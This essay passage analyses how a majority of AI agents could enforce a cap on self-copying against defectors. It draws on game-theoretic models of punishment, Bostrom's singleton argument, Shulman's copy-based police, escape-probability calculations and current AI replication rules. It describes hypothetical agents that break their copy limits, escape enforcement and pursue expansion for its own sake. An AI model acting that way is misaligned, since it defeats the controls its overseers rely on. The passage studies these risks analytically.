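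On average, forgoing autonomous agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output. This is a large sum, but some people would gladly give up that much to avoid losing control of AI. Forgoing agents is a different kind of restraint from capping copies, so the estimate can't be applied directly to the thousand agents. But it suggests that the temptation to drop a limit could be strong even if no defector appeared.

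Returning to restraint afterwards may be the hardest part. The agents that expanded most during the emergency would have the largest shares, and whichever agent cut back first would fall behind. Some may have grown used to the extra resources, or come to want growth for its own sake. Software copies are easy to shut down, so the majority could reverse its expansion in a day if its members acted together, but each would need to know that the others had shut down their copies too.

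## Who would have to enforce the limit, and for how long

Removing a defector early costs the majority less than racing it, but someone has to pay for the removal. Suppose finding and shutting down a defector costs $1 million, and each of the 999 restrained agents in the opening example loses $10,000 if nobody does it. Together they would lose almost $10 million, so the removal is worth paying for. But each agent would save only $10,000, so none would pay the $1 million alone. If they split the bill, each pays about $1,000, but each would still do better by letting the other 998 pay.

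Agents that obey a rule but leave its enforcement to others are *second-order free riders*. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) explains that these free riders do slightly better than enforcers, so enforcers become rarer until breaking the rule is advantageous again. Henrich and Boyd were dissatisfied with the usual solutions to this problem. Some theorists assume that a state does the punishing, which doesn't explain how the state arose. Others assume that punishing has no downside for the punisher, though it nearly always has some. A few let people punish those who fail to punish.

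### Punishing those who don't punish

Boyd and Richerson modelled this last possibility in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992). In their model, members of a group choose whether to cooperate and then whether to punish. Strict enforcers punish anyone who breaks the rule, and they count failing to punish as breaking it. Once strict enforcers are common, an agent that saves $1,000 by not punishing others loses more than that in penalties.

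The title includes "or anything else" because this kind of enforcement stabilizes whatever behaviour it applies to, whether or not the behaviour benefits the group. If every agent punishes those that run more than a hundred copies, and those that tolerate them, the cap could survive long after it had become pointless or harmful.

Henrich and Boyd thought that an endless chain of punishers punishing non-punishers "seems like a mathematical trick". They relied instead on people's tendency to copy whatever most others do. When nearly everyone obeys, enforcers have to act only on occasional mistakes, so a free rider saves very little and a weak habit of conformity can outweigh the temptation. In their model, the weight that people give to conformity, as opposed to copying whoever earns most, has to exceed roughly

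eφ/ρ,

where e is the rate of mistakes, φ is the cost of punishing someone and ρ is the loss to the person punished. If members make mistakes 1% of the time and punishing costs half as much as being punished, a weight of about 0.5% is enough. Without punishment, conformity would need a weight above 50% to keep people cooperating.

*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) uses a similar asymmetry to explain punishment in large groups. The burden of cooperating stays the same however many people defect, while the burden of being ready to punish shrinks as defectors become rarer. This helps AI agents less than it helps people, because much of the agents' effort goes into monitoring. Checking 100,000 copies for a year takes as much work when none defect as when ten do, and an agent might well stop checking after a few years without defectors.

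### Punishing together

These arguments mostly assume that enforcers are already common. Boyd (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, asked the harder question of how enforcement starts. In his model with Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, groups of 18 interact for 25 rounds on average. At the start, each member can give up some of its payoff to signal that it is willing to punish. Enforcers act only if enough others have signaled. Otherwise, they lose only what they gave up to signal.

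Enforcers also lose less by punishing when more of them take part. Each of n enforcers loses k/n², where k is what a lone enforcer would lose, so the group loses k/n in total, or a tenth of k if there are ten enforcers.

An enforcer gains from enforcing only when its group has exactly the minimum number of enforcers, because punishment would then stop without it. With fewer enforcers, its signal is wasted, and with more, it could have enjoyed the same cooperation without enforcing. This leads to a stable mixture of enforcers and others. With a minimum of only four enforcers out of 18, groups obtained about two thirds of the gains possible with higher minimums. Second-order free riders could enter this mixture, but they replaced the members who did not punish and cooperated only under threat, so the number of enforcers hardly changed.

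Enforcers still had difficulty spreading when they were rare. If groups form at random, a rare enforcer is usually the only one in its group and uses resources on a signal that has no effect. Rare enforcers did spread when group members were slightly related, at a level typical of human foraging groups, and cooperation produced four times what cooperators put in, but not when it produced only twice what they put in. Copies of one AI agent are far more alike than foragers are, but the 999 restrained lineages may belong to rival firms that have little reason to help one another.

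Cloud providers could use the model's design. Each might deposit money and promise to close defectors' accounts once 20 other providers had made the same promise. The deposit would make the promise credible, and the threshold would protect a provider from losing a customer to a competitor that did nothing.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) reduces the burden of enforcement by letting punishers ignore some offences. If each of the 999 agents acts on a given offence with a probability of 0.5%, about five act on average, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. This is enough only while a handful of enforcers can handle the defector. Krasnow and colleagues also allow punished free riders to start cooperating, so a punisher may gain a useful partner. A firm that lifted its cap for profit might start cooperating if punished, but an agent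 that values expansion for its own sake probably wouldn't.

Experiments with people give this mixed support. Boyd and his co-authors point out that when participants can't coordinate, the costs of punishment to both sides often exceed the benefits of the extra cooperation, and some participants punish people who did cooperate. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment increases cooperation in the laboratory but argues that neither ethnography nor the history of shared resources shows that it does so elsewhere. In the ethnographic work Boyd cites, people gossip first and punish only when most of the group thinks it legitimate. A majority that wants to stop a defector should therefore organize its enforcers beforehand rather than count on volunteers.

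### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Even a group that polices its members well may face outside competitors. Bostrom bases his case for a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making power, on this difficulty.

Bostrom observes that laws and customs partly determine which type of agent is fittest, so a society can change which type that is. His example is uploads that hand over more and more of their thinking to hired specialist modules, until nothing worth valuing is left of them. A society could ban the practice, but Bostrom considers a ban crude because some of this outsourcing is very productive. He prefers to tax it and subsidize the minds that people want to preserve. He would leave harmless agents alone, even joyless ones, since many would be useful.

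For self-copying agents, the tax could be simple. Each copy in the earlier example earns a surplus of $300 a month. A monthly tax of $300 on every copy beyond the hundredth would reduce the growth rate to zero, and agents that stopped at a hundred would pay nothing.

Voluntary spending wouldn't replace such a policy, because the survival of valuable kinds of mind is a public good, so the free-rider problem arises again. A million people may all want these minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes no visible difference and spends the money on something else.

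Now suppose only one region levies the tax, and it grows by 10% a year while an untaxed neighbour that starts at the same size grows by 15%. After 50 years, the taxed region produces about 10% of their combined output. Its share shrinks even if its government has kept every defector out, because selection now acts on regions. Bostrom expects this to happen much faster with uploads that copy themselves quickly. He adds that a government that foresees its decline may abandon the policy long before anyone overtakes it.

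A singleton has no outside competitors, so nothing penalizes it for growing more slowly than it could. Bostrom uses the word broadly enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of the leading powers, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced. A singleton might do little except uphold a few basic laws.

Bostrom specifies that his argument depends on the policy making the region less productive. A cap on copies might not reduce productivity if it prevented expensive accidents, or if other regions refused to trade with anyone who lacked a cap. A coalition that controlled something every defector needs, such as advanced chips, could enforce a cap far outside its own territory without governing the people there. Bostrom is persuasive on the narrower point that enforcement has to cover every place where a defector could grow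 quickly. One country's law won't cover all those places, but a world government may not be necessary.

### Whether a plural order can last

In an online exchange in March 2026, one participant argued that some faction often wins decisively, or at least negotiates a lasting bargain backed by force. Another replied that people assert this more than they demonstrate it, and pointed out that Europe's system of sovereign states has lasted for centuries and that many species of plankton have shared the oceans for far longer. The first participant answered that neither example involves competitors at the limits of technology, and that many balances in history held until something upset them, often suddenly.

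Millidge also cites plankton as evidence against the idea that competition leaves a single winner. Plankton species live in nearly uniform water and compete intensely, yet no species has displaced the rest. One reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common because others specialize in countering it. In the share equation, this means the growth advantage s falls as the share x rises. If a defector starts with an advantage of 20 percentage points a month and loses one point for every two points of share it gains, its share levels off at 40%.

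The many coexisting species of plankton are good evidence that one lineage needn't take everything, but not that restraint survives, because none of them holds back for the sake of the others. If many fast-growing AI lineages coexisted in the same way, no single lineage would have taken over, but the self-limiting agents would still have lost.

Millidge compares frequency-dependent selection to coalition politics, where weaker parties band together against whoever is taking over. He lists conditions under which such cooperation can last, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and the ability to remember who cheated. He also points out that an agent can be stronger than any other without being stronger than all the others combined. A defector lineage with 5% of all copies might be the largest in the world and still lose to the other 95% if they act together. If they do so permanently,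 they have formed what Bostrom would call a singleton, so this disagreement is partly about terminology.

Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists six ways to avoid near-subsistence incomes, including a singleton and the strong local defences described earlier. One commenter noted that without such defences, every nation would have to agree to limit its population. So the restrained majority can tolerate a few defectors if defence is easy, but otherwise a single holdout may be enough to make the limit fail.

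Dai's remaining scenarios give self-limiting agents less protection:

- Nations with too many people and too few machines might fall behind in wealth and power, so competition itself would discourage unlimited reproduction. For AI lineages, this might limit the number of copies, but it would still reward whoever accumulated the most resources.
- If economic growth had no physical limit, everyone could grow richer forever. A restrained agent would be safe from poverty, though its share could still shrink towards zero.
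- Ideas that lead people to spend their resources on spreading ideas, and not on having children, might keep numbers down. A lineage that resisted such ideas would then have the advantage.
- Wars, diseases or disasters might repeatedly cut the population. The lineage that recovered fastest would gain after each one.

Dai wrote the list in 2009 to argue against the view that a singleton was the main alternative to subsistence. In the 2026 exchange, he said that most of the scenarios with neither a singleton nor subsistence no longer seemed very plausible or attractive to him. His change of mind isn't proof, but it carries some weight because he had tried to find the alternatives himself.

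### Police made of copies

Copying could also solve the free-rider problem inside a police force. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers groups of related uploads whose members are willing to be deleted for their shared aims. He calls these groups superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies.

A superorganism could save an upload's state when it was most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times over, since no copy would be tired or bored. It could also give thousands of copies different training, test them, keep the best and delete the rest. Uploads that wanted to go on living would refuse such treatment and might fall behind in an unregulated market.

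The group's ability to trust its own members matters more for enforcement. It could test one copy exhaustively, including in staged situations, and then start as many identical copies as it needed. Copies might become different as they gained experience, so the group would soon replace each one with a fresh copy of the saved original. No member of a police force built this way would leave the work to others, and every officer would begin each shift with the same loyalties.

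Two governments that distrusted each other could inspect each other's territory. In Shulman's design, a joint team would contain copies from both sides and run inside a program whose code everyone could read. Each member could report a violation independently, but only in public messages too short to carry hidden information. Regular resets to a saved state would erase whatever else the team had seen, so neither side would need to fear spying. Such agreements could gradually link many superorganisms into a singleton.

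Shulman imagined one monitor for every resident. The opening example would then need 100,000 monitors, whereas the ten-minute monthly inspections in the earlier calculation needed 23. Constant observation would catch more, but it would use half of all the servers and be much more open to abuse.

Defectors could use the same methods, and might find them easier. A defector's lineage already consists of copies with one goal, while the majority has to coordinate 999 lineages with different owners. Shulman illustrates how dangerous such a rival could be with a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. A 90% chance of death would horrify individuals who cared about their own survival, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion and replace its members on captured hardware.

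A superorganism could also use its tight coordination to limit its own numbers and keep wages high, like Hanson's families of copies, and it wouldn't need a court to stop its members from making more copies. The advantage therefore goes to whichever side is better organized. Shulman expects competition between countries to make it hard for any one of them to forbid superorganisms. If economies double every few weeks, a country that refused them even briefly could be left unable to defend itself.

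### How long "eventually" takes

A singleton or a coalition would have to keep succeeding. Suppose one agent a month tries to escape its limits, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of growing past the escape size, beyond which enforcers can no longer remove copies fast enough. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one escape in n months is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If there is one attempt a month and a defence stops 999 out of 1,000, the chance that at least one attempt has succeeded reaches half after 693 months, or about 58 years. The defence is therefore more likely than not to fail within one human lifetime.

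| Chance of escape per month | Time until an escape is as likely as not | Chance of an escape within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 years | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 58 years | 70% |
| 0.01% | 578 years | 11% |
| 0.001% | about 5,800 years | 1.2% |

If the monthly chance of an escape never changes, an escape is certain in the long run, however small the chance. This is the strongest reason to expect that one unrestrained replicator will eventually get loose. The replicator might still not end up with most of the resources, because the other agents might match its growth, or every server and star might already belong to owners who can defend them.

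The monthly chance of an escape could also fall over time. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every ten years, the probability that an escape ever happens is about 16%. Each decade adds half as much risk as the one before, so the total levels off.

Bostrom suggests that a civilization spread across space might achieve this by building every colonist with a basic desire to obey a few fundamental laws, one of which would require any descendants to have the same desire. As technology improved, the laws would require stricter checks on each new generation, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The civilization could wait to expand until it had learned to do this reliably.

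To leave any chance that an escape never happens, its monthly probability must approach zero fast enough. If it is 0.1% in the first month, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, it approaches zero, but an escape is still certain eventually. The distinction has no practical importance in this case, because the chance of an escape wouldn't reach half for more than 10^300 months. Knowing that an escape will happen eventually is therefore of little use without knowing the rate.

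Adding independent layers of defence is a more immediate way to lower the chance. Three checks that each miss one attempt in ten let through 0.1% of attempts. A fourth cuts this to 0.01% and extends the 58 years to 578. One commenter on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* compared this to the body's defences against cancer. Society, acting as a weak kind of singleton, might contain runaway reproduction indefinitely if it adds layers of control faster than harmful mutations accumulate. The benefit is smaller if the same trick defeats several layers.

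An escape becomes more likely as the population of agents grows. If the number of monthly attempts doubles every two years while each keeps its 0.1% chance of success, the cumulative chance of an escape reaches 50% in just under nine years. Defenders can learn from failed attempts, but so can defectors, and nobody has measured which improves faster. The 0.1% in these examples is also an assumption. The examples still give good reason to remove defectors that get through rather than rely on a perfect barrier.

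### The dangers of control

Enforcing the limit for centuries would take a great deal of power. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith said the usual answer to locust-like values is to stop such agents from arising or from growing too strong. Enforcers might have to restrict reproduction, space travel, weapons and even technological progress. He compared this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

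Carlsmith doubted that anyone could enforce the limit reliably. The enforcers would have to foresee new technologies and quarrels among themselves, and preserve their own values while still letting them change. Selection would also continue inside the system they controlled. An official who wants power for its own sake may rise faster than one who wants it only to enforce the limit, so the enforcers could develop the values they are supposed to prevent.

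Even if control is possible, it may not take the form its supporters intended. The worst outcome is a tyranny that nobody can remove, which both Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge as a risk of their proposals. The repeated-attempts calculation applies to this risk too. If a global enforcement body has a 0.1% chance each month of becoming a permanent tyranny, it has about a 50% chance of becoming one within 58 years. Someone who considers tyranny as bad as a defector's victory should reject any new enforcement power that raises the monthly chance of tyranny by more than it lowers the monthly chance of an escape.

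Carlsmith also worried about milder failures. A world that suppresses competition might stagnate, become incompetent or lose its variety. Guilds and monopolies often keep out newcomers who threaten only the existing members, and an authority over AI copying could do the same. Established agents would benefit from calling any fast-growing competitor a defector. Carlsmith ended his talk by reading a Louise Glück poem in which a weed tells the gardener that it is not the enemy.

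Bostrom answers the fear of stagnation by arguing that a singleton could allow experiments because it could still intervene later. That is reasonable if the singleton notices trouble before a replicator reaches the escape size. It would be safer to keep the forbidden range narrow. An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that society could permit every kind of value except locust-like ones. Carlsmith replied that other values might cause similar problems, but agreed that the task would be easier if only a narrow range did. He concluded that the best futures probably need considerable limits on competition, at least against agents with locust-like values, despite the dangers.

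### Rules on AI copying today

Existing rules are far more modest than anything Bostrom or Carlsmith discusses. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. One of its red lines is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement is not binding, and it sets no limit on the number of copies, so an owner who approved a million of them would still comply.

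Two months later, ministers at the AI summit in Seoul recognized that replication without human approval could pose severe risks, but they didn't prohibit it. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and the organizers gave self-replication as one example.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a legal rule. Its introductory text mentions models that make copies of themselves among the risks of general-purpose AI. Since August 2025, its binding articles have required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such systemic risks, but the Act doesn't set a limit on the number of copies.

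Companies have mostly treated self-copying as an ability to test for. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included a warning threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 listed autonomous replication as a subject for further research, outside the main categories with fixed thresholds. These policies cover each company's own models, and nobody can enforce them on a stranger who downloads an open-weight model.

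Ordinary criminal law already forbids a defector's operators from breaking into other people's computers. But an agent that rents its servers, pays its bills and has its owner's approval could keep copying itself without violating any of the rules described here.
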